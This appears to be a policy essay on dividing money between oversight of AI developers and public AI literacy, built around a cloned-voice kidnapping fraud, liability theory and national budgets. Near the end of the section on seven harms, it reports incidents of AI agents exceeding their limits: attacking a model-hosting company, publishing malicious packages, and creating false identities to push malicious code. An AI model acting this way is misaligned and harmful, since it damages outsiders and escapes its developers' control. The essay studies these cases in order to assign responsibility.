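# Allocating Resources Between Oversight of AI Developers and Public AI Literacy

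## Two ways to protect people from AI, and why they compete for money

Governments, foundations and companies spend money on protecting people from harm by artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. One is oversight of developers, which includes rules, inspections, tests and enforcement aimed at those who build AI models. Alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, is related to oversight because it also changes the product before the public uses it. The other is AI literacy, the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, use and judge AI systems and their output. A telephone fraud in California in May 2026 shows where each kind of spending can help and how large the gap between them is.

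### A call in a daughter's voice

On the morning of 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unidentified number. A man said that he had her daughter, and then she heard a crying, panicking voice that she immediately took for her daughter's. In *The Worst Day of My Life*, her testimony to a US Senate committee, Del Mastro (2026) described the next five and a half hours. The caller claimed to work for a drug cartel, demanded $20,000 and stayed on the line throughout, listening for any sign that she was talking to someone else. She and her husband made four cash transfers to Mexico, totalling $5,400. The caller then said that he had released her daughter outside a shop. Her daughter was not there, so Del Mastro rang her, and she answered from work.

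Nobody has proved that software made the voice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* says the scammers "reportedly" used AI. The case is also not typical of fraud. In a Gallup survey cited in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), 12% of the scams that Americans reported involved AI or a deepfake, though victims do not always know when AI was used. But if the voice was a clone, spending in any of several areas could have prevented the family's $5,400 loss.

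The earliest place to intervene was the cloning product. Consumer Reports assessed six companies in March 2025 for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Arshad reports that their users only had to tick a box stating that they had a legal right to the voice. The other two had made cloning without consent harder, so a commercial firm could provide such a safeguard, and a regulator could have required it of the rest. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked US authorities to investigate one of the four, Speechify, alleging that it still had virtually no meaningful safeguards.

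*The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), testimony for the same federation, describes a "scam stack" that carries a fraud to its victim: data brokers who sell personal details, phone networks and advertising platforms that deliver the approach, payment firms that move the money, and reporting systems that respond too slowly. *Testimony of Paul Benda* (Benda, 2026), given for the American Bankers Association, calls for phone companies to verify that a caller has the right to the number on display. It describes one provider that went from no calls to more than 136 million in a single month, most of them apparently illegal. Banks have an interest in shifting responsibility to phone companies and social media platforms, but the example shows a point at which a regulator could have stepped in before any victim answered the phone.

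Del Mastro could not send $500 from one supermarket, but a pharmacy accepted the transfer. The recipients could collect the cash within ten minutes. A hold until the next day would have saved all the money, since the lie lasted less than six hours. Winters supports a bill on short-term holds by financial institutions. A committee of the House of Representatives approved the bill by 51 votes to 0. To help a family like this one, the holds would have to cover money-transfer desks in shops as well as bank accounts.

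The cheapest safeguard was for Del Mastro to check the story herself. A call to her daughter ended the fraud, and could have ended it at breakfast. Benda recommends that families agree on a private password and that anyone who gets a call like the one Del Mastro received hang up and ring back on a known number. This advice costs almost nothing per household, but people need it beforehand and have to follow it even when threatened. The caller told Del Mastro that if they lost touch she would not see her daughter again. After the loss, money could still have paid for faster tracing, compensation or tax relief.

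### From development to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to order these points. It divides the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event has a wider impact. People can intervene just before each step. The chain for the kidnapping call, assuming the voice was cloned, looks like this.

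| Step | In the fraud | What money can buy just before it | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A firm builds software that imitates a voice from a short recording | Tests and rules for new models; research on refusing harmful requests; output that others can identify as synthetic | Capability-modifying |
| Diffusion | The software reaches anyone with an account | Consent checks, gradual release, removal of abusive customers | Capability-modifying |
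| Use | A criminal clones the voice and calls | Caller verification, limits on the sale of personal data, prosecution | Adaptation: avoidance |
| Initial harm | A parent believes the call and pays | Family passwords, trained shop staff, payment holds | Adaptation: defence |
| Impact | The savings are gone and the family is shaken | Compensation, recovery of funds, tax relief | Adaptation: remedy |

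Capability-modifying measures change which AI capabilities developers build or who can access them. Adaptation reduces the damage those capabilities do, without changing them or who can access them. Bernardi and colleagues borrow the distinction from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from building flood defences, and cite an estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

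Oversight of developers and alignment research belong mostly in the first two rows. Literacy belongs mostly in the fourth, because it doesn't prevent the call but makes it less likely to succeed. These placements depend on which harm one picks. When Bernardi and colleagues apply the chain to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, the "use" is institutions handing decisions to AI, and alignment research appears under defence. "Regulation" also covers more than oversight of developers. A law against election interference by AI regulates the person who misuses the tool, and a rule requiring payment holds regulates banks.

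Their case for spending more on adaptation has three parts. First, the cost of training a model with a given ability keeps falling, so more actors can build one, and supervising all of them becomes both impractical and undesirable. Second, safeguards fail, since users can trick models into ignoring them, and anyone who holds a model's trained parameters can often remove them cheaply. Third, restrictions at the source limit good uses as well as bad ones. Voice cloning, for example, has honest uses in audio editing and narration, and the capability has already spread. In an April 2026 letter to the head of the cloning company ElevenLabs, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited research that found real-time cloning to be within reach of people with limited technical skill. A consent check at one firm would stop some of these people and send others elsewhere, which is a reason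 to also have measures that limit harm after a voice has been cloned. The check is still useful, because a criminal who has to find another tool loses time and perhaps ends up with a worse one.

### Literacy is one part of adaptation

This is not yet an argument for literacy in particular, because only two of the adaptation measures in the table, the family password and the training of shop staff, depend on people learning something. Bernardi and colleagues suggest responding to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure with AI tools that find and patch security flaws, networks for sharing information about attacks, compensation schemes, backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Better AI literacy is one of their nine recommendations, along with incident reporting and investment in defensive AI.

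*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) gives AI literacy a similar rank. It proposes indicators of how well a country could withstand the risks of advanced AI. For cyber risks, the possible indicators of long-term adaptive capacity include literacy, the supply of security specialists, products that are secure by design and the protection of infrastructure. For chemical and biological attacks, the list includes the preparedness of citizens but not AI literacy. The paper calls the selection illustrative and does not weight it, so it cannot be used to estimate how much literacy contributes. But because the list includes so many other factors, their contributions would have to be subtracted from any benefit credited to "adaptation" to find the return on teaching people about AI.

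User capacity is AI literacy plus the tools, time and support that people and organisations need to act on it. For example, a bank has user capacity if its clerks know the signs of a coached customer, which is literacy, and also have permission to delay the payment.

### What counts as AI literacy

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, AI literacy means the "skills, knowledge and understanding" people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. The Act applies the term to providers, to deployers and to anyone whom an AI system affects. *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces this definition. Providers are, roughly, the developers, and deployers are organisations that use AI systems in their own work.

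The definition covers more people than the duty attached to it. Article 4 of the Act obliges providers and deployers to support literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, but it does not require anyone to teach the affected public. A European in Del Mastro's position would arguably fall under the definition but outside the duty. The duty has also become weaker. As Interface explains in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), organisations originally had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level" of literacy. Since July 2026 they have had to "support the development" of it, and the amended text adds that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

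Education researchers start from the learner rather than the law. Duri Long and Brian Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), which Bernardi and colleagues cite for their own recommendation, defines AI literacy as a set of competencies for evaluating AI technologies critically, communicating and collaborating with AI effectively, and using it as a tool online, at home and at work. This definition explicitly includes critical evaluation, while the EU definition refers more vaguely to awareness. But it describes people who interact with AI systems and barely covers people on whom others use them, whom the EU definition at least mentions. Neither definition mentions the ability to withstand deception by a criminal using an AI tool.

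Programmes sold as AI literacy therefore teach at least four different things:

- Skill in using tools means getting useful work out of a chatbot or an image generator. It raises productivity, and a fraudster can have plenty of it.
- Judging output means noticing when an AI system is wrong. Its purpose is to prevent overreliance, which is accepting the system's output when it is wrong.
- Recognising manipulation means seeing through fake voices, images and messages, or at least refusing to act on them before checking.
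- Understanding AI as a citizen means knowing how AI affects decisions about oneself and having grounds for a view on how society should govern it. In a recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles of the AI Act, the European Union (2024) separates the knowledge affected people need about such decisions from the knowledge needed to operate a system or interpret its output.

A budget line for "AI literacy" can pay for any of these, and a workplace course on tools would have done little for Del Mastro. Even within the third item, the content matters. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time and correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan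 and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan in advance, found that people did better than chance at telling real voices from synthetic ones. These findings are compatible, because people can do better than chance and still be fooled far too often to protect their savings.

Laboratory listeners may also differ from parents. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that its participants did not know the speakers, and that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the voice well. Del Mastro knew the voice very well and believed it, but hers is only one case, and she was frightened and listening over the telephone. The password works however good the clone is. It is probably the most useful lesson a literacy programme could have given her, even though it teaches almost nothing about AI. Benda's advice follows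 the same principle of changing how people decide to pay instead of asking them to become experts in deepfakes.

### What is scarce

Competition for money often only partly explains the trade-off between overseeing AI developers and teaching the public about AI. In the UK, the Department for Education funds schools in England, while the technology department houses the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and funds safety research, so a school that drops an hour of AI lessons does not free up an hour of model testing. The Treasury sets both departments' totals, so the two programmes compete to some extent, but each also competes with hospitals, roads and all other public spending. Current spending on the two is also very unequal and hard to compare, which makes a simple transfer between them even harder to picture.

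The two approaches more plausibly compete for legislators' time. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the EU regulation that softened the literacy duty in 2026 also postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems, added new prohibitions and widened the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's own body for AI. The same negotiation therefore covered both approaches. This does not prove that the negotiators traded one against the other, and a package can save time by carrying several changes at once. The demand on legislators' time is easier to see in the United States, where Winters backs at least seven federal bills by name, on subjects from scam advertisements to chatbots to the taxation of victims' losses. Benda has eight recommendations, most of which need Congress to act. The last, a common public message about pausing and checking, could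 largely go ahead without a new law, so public education hardly competes with developer rules where floor time is the main constraint.

Oversight and literacy programs can also compete for expert staff, who can be scarcer than money. The EU's AI Office, whose enforcement role has grown, also helps member states carry out Article 4 of the AI Act, which covers AI literacy. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the office has hosted a webinar on literacy and keeps a list of good practices. If the same officials do both jobs, time spent on one reduces the time left for the other. But the jobs often need different people. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities takes rare skills, while a literacy campaign mostly needs teachers, librarians and bank staff. Campaigns compete with oversight for specialists when they need them to keep their content current, and that need grows as AI changes faster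 than the institutions around it.

Political attention is different again, because one event can serve both causes. The Senate Aging Committee's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) records a single afternoon's hearing, whose written testimony included both advice for families and proposals for binding rules on companies. The two causes compete for attention once politicians treat a literacy campaign as a reason to leave the rules unchanged. Winters raises a related concern, warning that individual vigilance is no longer a sufficient defence and that blaming victims may make the problem worse.

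The choice is a real trade-off when one decision-maker controls a resource that could go to either use but does not have enough of it for both. A foundation with a single grant budget for AI faces this trade-off every year. So does a company whose few safety engineers can either build a consent check or design warnings for users, and so does a government that must divide a fixed sum it has announced for AI safety. The figure to compare is the marginal return, which is the harm that the next unit of money would prevent. The average success of past spending can mislead, because the first leaflet about family passwords may prevent much more harm than the fifth.

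This trade-off is weak or absent when the funds come from separate budgets that nobody can merge, or when a law puts most of the cost on someone else. For example, if a rule required cloning companies to verify consent, the companies would pay for the checks and the public would pay for enforcement. Some spending also serves both oversight and public literacy, so a funder does not have to choose between them. Bernardi and colleagues recommend a system for reporting AI incidents, which regulators can use to see which products criminals favour and the public can use to learn which frauds are circulating.

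## Which harms users can prevent and which only developers or governments can

Teaching people about AI can reduce a harm only if they can do something about it. Even a good course on chatbots would not help a patient whose hospital loses its records to hackers. To find out if education could work against a given harm, a funder can ask whether the person exposed can see the danger, whether they can act in time, and whether their care protects anyone else.

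### Three tests

People can recognize a danger without understanding the technology behind it, but only if they can observe some difference between the harmful case and the harmless one. For example, they can notice that a caller is demanding cash and secrecy, but they can't tell from a fluent answer that the drug dose it gives is wrong unless they already know the right dose.

People can act in time only if they have an option available that is less burdensome than the harm. Del Mastro could have called her daughter, but a patient cannot patch a hospital's server. Preparation sometimes makes up for a lack of time, as when a family agrees on a password in advance and so makes the hard decision while calm.

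Whether a safeguard also protects other people mostly affects its cost. A fraudster who fails with one family calls the next, so a programme that works household by household has to reach nearly all of them. A hospital that secures its network protects all its patients at once, including those who have never heard of AI.

Who bears a harm also affects the motive to prevent it. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A voice-cloning firm that skips consent checks saves money, while strangers bear the losses. Teaching the firm's customers to use its product well doesn't address this, because the customers aren't the ones being harmed. Externalities can also be good. If enough people hung up on fake kidnapping calls and rang the relative themselves, the scam would stop making money, and even families who didn't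 check would be safer. Individual families have little reason to make the effort for that wider benefit, which is an argument for using public money to teach the habit.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, dealt with a similar problem in accident law. Courts traditionally ask who was at fault. Under a formula that the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose cost B was less than the probability P of the accident times the loss L (B < PL). Calabresi proposed placing the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider" instead. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, the court then only has to decide who was best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party pays for the accidents, so it has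 a reason to find out which precautions are worth buying. A manufacturer can also spread the cost over all its customers through its prices, which in effect insures them.

Pardolesi and Tassone describe an Italian case in which a pupil was badly hurt when she fell against the glass wall of a school gym during a lesson. In 2003 the Tribunal of Venice held the education authorities liable, reasoning that only they could control the risk. Her only precaution would have been to overestimate the danger and give up gymnastics, which the court also considered inefficient. Some warnings about AI could similarly lead people to avoid a useful tool altogether, which would protect them from its errors but deprive them of its benefits.

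The main objection is that there may be no single cheapest avoider. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, distinguish "alternative care", where one party's precaution makes the other's less useful, from "joint care", where each makes the other's more useful. If the two parties spend x and y on care and the expected loss is l(x, y), the social goal is to minimize l(x, y) + x + y. Suppose an intrusion would cost a hospital $10 million, its software supplier could repair the flaw for $1 million, and the hospital could install the repair for $500,000. The loss is prevented only if both pay, for a total of $1.5 million. A court looking for one cheapest avoider might pick the hospital, which would have nothing to install unless the supplier repaired the flaw.

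When either party could prevent a harm, an arrangement called alternative care, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that parties who do not know each other's costs cannot predict whom a court will hold liable. Each party's care also lowers the other's expected costs, so both spend too little. For example, a cloning company may count on families to be wary while the families assume that the company checks its customers. A fine for skipping the check removes this problem, because the company pays it whether or not a fraud follows. The result favours regulation over lawsuits, though it assumes an ideal regulator that industry has not captured. The paper also finds that liability can work if a party may recover what it spent on care, since that care benefits both sides. A public subsidy for security or training rests on similar reasoning.

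Calabresi's test should also apply only to parties the law can reach. A fraudster can prevent a fraud most easily, by not committing it, but he may be abroad and anonymous. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which deals with AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, suggests allocating liability according to each actor's ability to prevent harm and resources to remedy it. A large developer has far more of both than a teenager does.

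### Seven harms compared

The table applies the tests to the people who suffer each harm. The main victim was using the AI system in only three of the seven cases.

| Harm | Who is hurt | Can they see it? | Can they act in time? | Does their care protect others? | Who can prevent it cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice fraud | The person who answers the phone | Not by ear, but the demand gives it away | Yes, if they have prepared | Hardly | Households, payment firms, cloning companies |
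| Wrong medical advice | The user, or someone in the user's care | Sometimes | Usually, except in an emergency | Only dependants, unless the user is a clinician | Developers and users together |
| Political persuasion by chatbot | The user, and other citizens | Rarely from one conversation | Yes, before voting | A little | Developers and outside testers |
| A teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot | The user | Poorly, and less as it deepens | Rarely without help | No | Developers, then parents |
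| AI-aided intrusion into a hospital | Patients and staff | Patients cannot; the hospital's technicians often can | Patients cannot; the hospital can | The hospital's care protects all its patients | Hospitals and software suppliers together |
| Help with a biological weapon | Anyone | No | No | Very little before an outbreak | Developers before release, suppliers of materials, governments |
| A model acting against its developer's intent | Outsiders whose systems it reaches | Seldom in advance | Sometimes | Yes, if they run shared software | Developers, test organisers, software platforms |

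### Where the person at risk can help

Cloned-voice fraud passes the first test only if people look for the right thing. Barrington and colleagues showed that listeners are poor at recognising clones, and practice may not help. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake voices but left them no better at telling fake from real. In Arshad's article, a researcher on voice and persuasion says that a familiar voice lowers people's defences.

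A scam caller's demands are easier to recognise than a cloned voice. *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (CyberSec24, 2026) summarises a November 2026 warning from the US Federal Trade Commission that these callers create panic, ask for secrecy and want money quickly by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card. A better clone does not hide these signs, and most people can also ring back to check. But teaching people to do this protects one household at a time, and *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) reports that the FBI has received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI.

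Once a precaution is well known, courts may start to blame victims who did not take it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in several cases. In one, a fake kidnapping, the wife's online videos had made the cloning possible and the husband had failed to check the story. Participants divided fault among the victim, the company offering the AI system, the system's user and the system itself, then divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally bear fault.

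Across all four scenarios, 97 sets of answers initially gave the system some of the blame. In 71 of them, the company did not take on all of that blame, and in 40 the victim's share rose. Some of this is arithmetic, because everyone's share rises if jurors simply rescale the remaining parties' shares to 100%. Excluding that effect, the victim's share still rose in 13 of 95 sets. The kidnapping is a weak example, since only about 16% of answers there initially blamed the system. But even a small shift can matter, because under the American doctrine of contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault receives nothing.

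Wrong medical advice is harder to spot than fraud because it doesn't come with a suspicious demand. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object to the notice under ChatGPT's answers that tells users to check important information. They argue that it shifts the work of checking to users while ChatGPT's confident tone discourages them from doing it. The notice also doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and users who could check every answer would have little need for the chatbot.

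Users can still check the chatbot's answers before making decisions that are hard to undo. Asking a pharmacist about a dose, for example, takes a few minutes. Such selective checking works only if the developer makes errors rare enough and uncertainty clear enough, so this is mostly a case of joint care by users and developers. In an emergency, however, the user may have no time to check, and the person at risk may not be the user, as when a parent consults the chatbot about a sick child.

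Maitra and colleagues accept that professionals such as lawyers have a duty to verify AI output. The same duty would also do more good for clinicians, because one doctor who catches errors protects hundreds of patients. Spending on medical AI literacy is therefore probably more effective in hospitals and surgeries than on leaflets for the public, provided that the training changes what people do, which experiments would need to test.

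### Harms that build up out of sight

A voter who discusses politics with a chatbot can catch a false statement, but she cannot tell whether the chatbot leans the same way in a million other conversations. She usually has weeks to check other sources before an election, but however careful she is, she is bound by a result that other people's votes also decide. Bernardi and colleagues list public awareness campaigns among the defences against AI-made election material, along with tools for detecting it and labels showing where it came from. Labels are little help when the voter already knows she is talking to a machine.

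A developer or outside tester can check a chatbot for political bias by asking it the same political questions many times, which no single user would do. But leaving this to regulators has a weakness, because a government has a stake in whether chatbots are judged politically fair. Citizens who can compare sources are a safeguard against both biased regulators and biased chatbots.

Dependence on a companion chatbot also develops over many conversations, and it may damage the judgement a user needs to notice it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) discusses emotional dependence and a weakening ability to test beliefs against reality. Both harms are hard for a user to recognise, but the developer can watch for patterns across all its users. The paper argues that developers should have a duty to do so, under review by outsiders with no commercial ties to them. Otherwise a developer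 could build its product so that nobody can detect the patterns, and give users' privacy as the reason.

Teenagers are poorly placed on all three tests, and Maitra and colleagues criticise companies for responding with disclaimers. They report that Character.ai reminds users that its characters are not real people, and that Replika, another companion service, still had no effective age check in late 2025. Stronger measures also have drawbacks, because age checks require adults to identify themselves and monitoring means that someone analyses very private conversations.

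Parents may notice lost sleep or withdrawal from friends before any company acts, so teaching them what to look for has some value. It won't help children whose parents are absent or are themselves the problem. Similarly, adults in a mental health crisis see an on-screen warning when they are least able to use it. Safe default settings and a route to human help will probably protect both groups better than instruction.

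### Organisations that protect other people

The strongest recent evidence that users can prevent some harms themselves comes from cybersecurity. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The agency said that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new. The attackers used software first designed for testing defences, which searches quickly, exhaustively and cheaply for weaknesses such as a forgotten key.

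The finding covers several sectors, but a hospital shows why it matters for allocating money. Patients cannot see or fix the weakness, and they usually cannot choose another hospital. The hospital can see and fix the weakness, and doing so protects all its patients. Controls on developers would also have addressed only part of the problem, because the attackers relied on cheap open models as well as illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. A developer can cut off a reseller, but not someone running a downloaded model on their own machine.

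Hospitals mostly need staff, equipment and time here, rather than awareness. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said earlier that month that organisations had tolerated such flaws for far too long. If they have known what to do for years, another campaign telling them to do it will probably achieve little. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC itself complains about "tech on the cheap".

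The finding has two limitations. The NCSC can only count attacks it knows about, and it says current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Stealthier attacks would be missing from its sample. Hospitals also depend on their suppliers. Horne pointed out that large technology firms now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and hospitals can't install a fix until a supplier has made it.

A week later the NCSC published a more worried assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, although nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC again directed its advice at organisations, telling them to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. That is hard for a hospital that cannot switch off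 its machines at will. Limits on who can use the strongest new models would give it more time, so developer controls are still useful alongside the advice to organisations.

### Victims who never used the model

Public AI literacy can do almost nothing to protect people from a biological weapon. The people at risk are not part of the attacker's conversation with the model, and their first sign of an attack may be illness. A developer can remove dangerous knowledge from a model or block requests for it. Bernardi and colleagues note that restrictions on virology also hinder students and scientists who work against disease, which is a reason to restrict narrowly or give verified researchers more access.

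Developers are much less able to prevent harm from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. Once a third party has removed the safeguards, the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the altered copy. Bernardi and colleagues mention techniques that are harder to undo, including "unlearning", which removes a capability from the model. The developer can therefore act most reliably before release, when it can still test the model, remove dangerous knowledge or decide not to publish the parameters.

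The threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to make a developer guard against biological attacks. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that harm may fall outside a developer's liability when a user deliberately gets round sound safeguards, though it does not treat this as an absolute defence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) refers to its author's case for strict liability towards third parties, which means liability without proof of carelessness. But this would apply to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents rather than to deliberate attacks, and no damages could make up for a large epidemic. Rules that apply before a model's release suit this harm better, as does spending on checks by firms that sell biological materials and on early detection of outbreaks. The checks and early detection still work when the attacker has a model that no regulator can recall.

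The last harm in the table has no human attacker. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects incidents from 2026 in which AI agents departed from their instructions or limits. In July, about 700 agents from an internal OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 computers. Tests of developers' models can also endanger outsiders. In AISI's evaluations, which deliberately allowed internet access, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some agents created false identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code.

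The maintainer, an outsider, refused and so protected others. Software platforms could also have intervened cheaply, such as by blocking disposable email addresses and checking identities. Lemieux and Abouzeid nevertheless give developers primary responsibility in most of the cases, because developers design the training rewards, monitor the agents and can stop them. They add that a victim who could have taken a precaution did not necessarily have a duty to take it. This corrects an overly simple reading of Calabresi. A volunteer maintainer may be able to guard against a malicious package at the lowest cost, but the company whose agent wrote the package can be made to pay that cost.

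## How much is now spent on each

Public money for overseeing AI developers goes mostly to a few named bodies, so it is fairly easy to find. Money for AI literacy is scattered across school budgets, job-training schemes and company grants, and much of it is spent on things other than protection. Neither total is complete. For example, courts and consumer-protection agencies also act against AI companies, but they rarely publish how much they spend on this.

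### Testing and enforcement bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66m per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. It can also draw on over £15m in grants for outside research, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5bn. The £1.5bn is not institute spending, since the institute doesn't own the computers and shares them with other users, but the access saves it from having to rent machines. Some of the institute's work, such as research on making society more resilient to AI, falls outside oversight of developers.

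Some reports put the institute's funding at £360m. That is consistent with an annual budget of £66m if the larger figure is a multi-year total, covering about five and a half years. An Associated Press article of November 2026, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), supports £66m as the annual figure. It puts the US testing centre's $10m a year at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80m, close to £66m and far below £360m.

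The US centre, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and now CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The centre has recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Congress's agreement for fiscal year 2026, which Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes, gives the centre "up to" $10m. The agreement also requires NIST to spend at least $55m on AI research and measurement science, some of which may help with testing models. The wording doesn't make clear whether the $10m is part of the $55m.

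The European Union's AI Office tests models and also enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose AI. It started in 2024 with about €46.5m, which the European Commission moved from existing programmes, and the Commission counted more than 125 staff there in 2025. Both figures include people and money for promoting AI in European science and industry, so they overstate what the EU spent on oversight at the time. They may understate what it spends now, because the office gained a wider enforcement role in 2026.

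Canada's federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$50m over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, an average of C$10m a year. The institute does research and has no regulatory powers.

### The House Science Committee's votes in June 2026

On 25 June 2026, the science committee of the US House of Representatives considered both kinds of spending at one markup, a session where members amend bills and vote on whether to advance them. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the testing centre in law. The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20m a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

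An authorisation permits a programme and suggests its size, but separate appropriations bills set its funding each year. The centre could therefore get the full authorisation of $120m over six years and still receive $10m a year.

Obernolte himself called the $20m "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100m a year, arguing that the centre would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. The $100m would have been ten times the centre's current funding and, by the Associated Press's comparison, somewhat more than AISI gets. He then withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also wanted more than $20m but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

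Obernolte also offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap may matter as much as the budget. If the centre has already hired as many experts as the law allows, it can spend extra money on computing time or outside contracts, but not on more of the people who design the tests.

At the same markup, the committee advanced a bill directing the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research and science education, to support AI literacy programmes from kindergarten through secondary school. Roll Call gives no amount for this bill. The committee also approved bills to expand the NSF's AI education and workforce training, to train people who can build trustworthy AI systems, and to have NIST set up a voluntary programme for tracking flaws in AI. It also voted to make permanent the National AI Research Resource,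 which gives researchers and students access to computing power and data.

Members did not have to choose between testing and teaching that day, because none of the votes provided any money. They will have to choose, at least indirectly, when they appropriate funds. The same annual bill funds NIST and the NSF, along with the FBI and NASA, so another $10m for the testing centre could come from school programmes or just as easily from NASA's Moon missions.

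### What Congress may provide for 2027

The House and Senate disagree about next year's total for both agencies. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 (AERA, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*, 2026). The bill would give the NSF $7.0bn, about 20% less than in 2026, though the president had asked for a cut of nearly 55% (COSSA, *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a more generous bill on 12 November. The majority's summary, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $8.8bn for the NSF and $1.1bn for NIST, but no separate amount for the testing centre.

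The NIST figure is probably not comparable with the $1.85bn that Federal Budget IQ reports for 2026, so the apparent steep cut is probably misleading. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) describes the House plan of about $1bn as a cut of $160m, which implies a 2026 budget of about $1.16bn. The rest of the $1.85bn is probably money that members of Congress earmarked for projects in their own districts and states. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats also exclude such projects from their figure of $725m for NIST's research in the House plan. Measured against $1.16bn, the Senate would cut NIST slightly and the House by about 14%.

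AERA also reports that the House would merge the NSF's science education budget into its main research account. The committee's report supports a range of education activities, but a new school AI literacy programme would then compete with research grants for money inside a smaller agency. Nobody knows yet which version will prevail. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* says negotiations are continuing and the current stopgap funding runs out on 11 December 2026.

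### Courses for students, teachers and workers

Canada has the clearest price for a national literacy programme. Friesen (2026), in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*, reports that the federal government is spending C$13m on an initiative it launched on 9 September. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, a research organisation known as Amii, is running it. As Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) explains, there are three streams:

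- Up to one million university and college students can take a free three-hour course, if their institution joins the scheme.
- More than 50,000 school teachers are to get training and classroom materials, in six chapters released over the autumn.
- Other Canadians are to get a course through community organisations later in the year, and eventually direct access online. This stream has no target number.

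The courses are meant to help people assess AI-generated information and recognise bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. They also teach people to use AI and prepare students for work. The announcement points workers and job seekers to more short AI courses on the government's job site. The initiative therefore covers at least two of the four things programmes call AI literacy (skill with tools and judging output). A budget total does not include how the three hours are divided between them.

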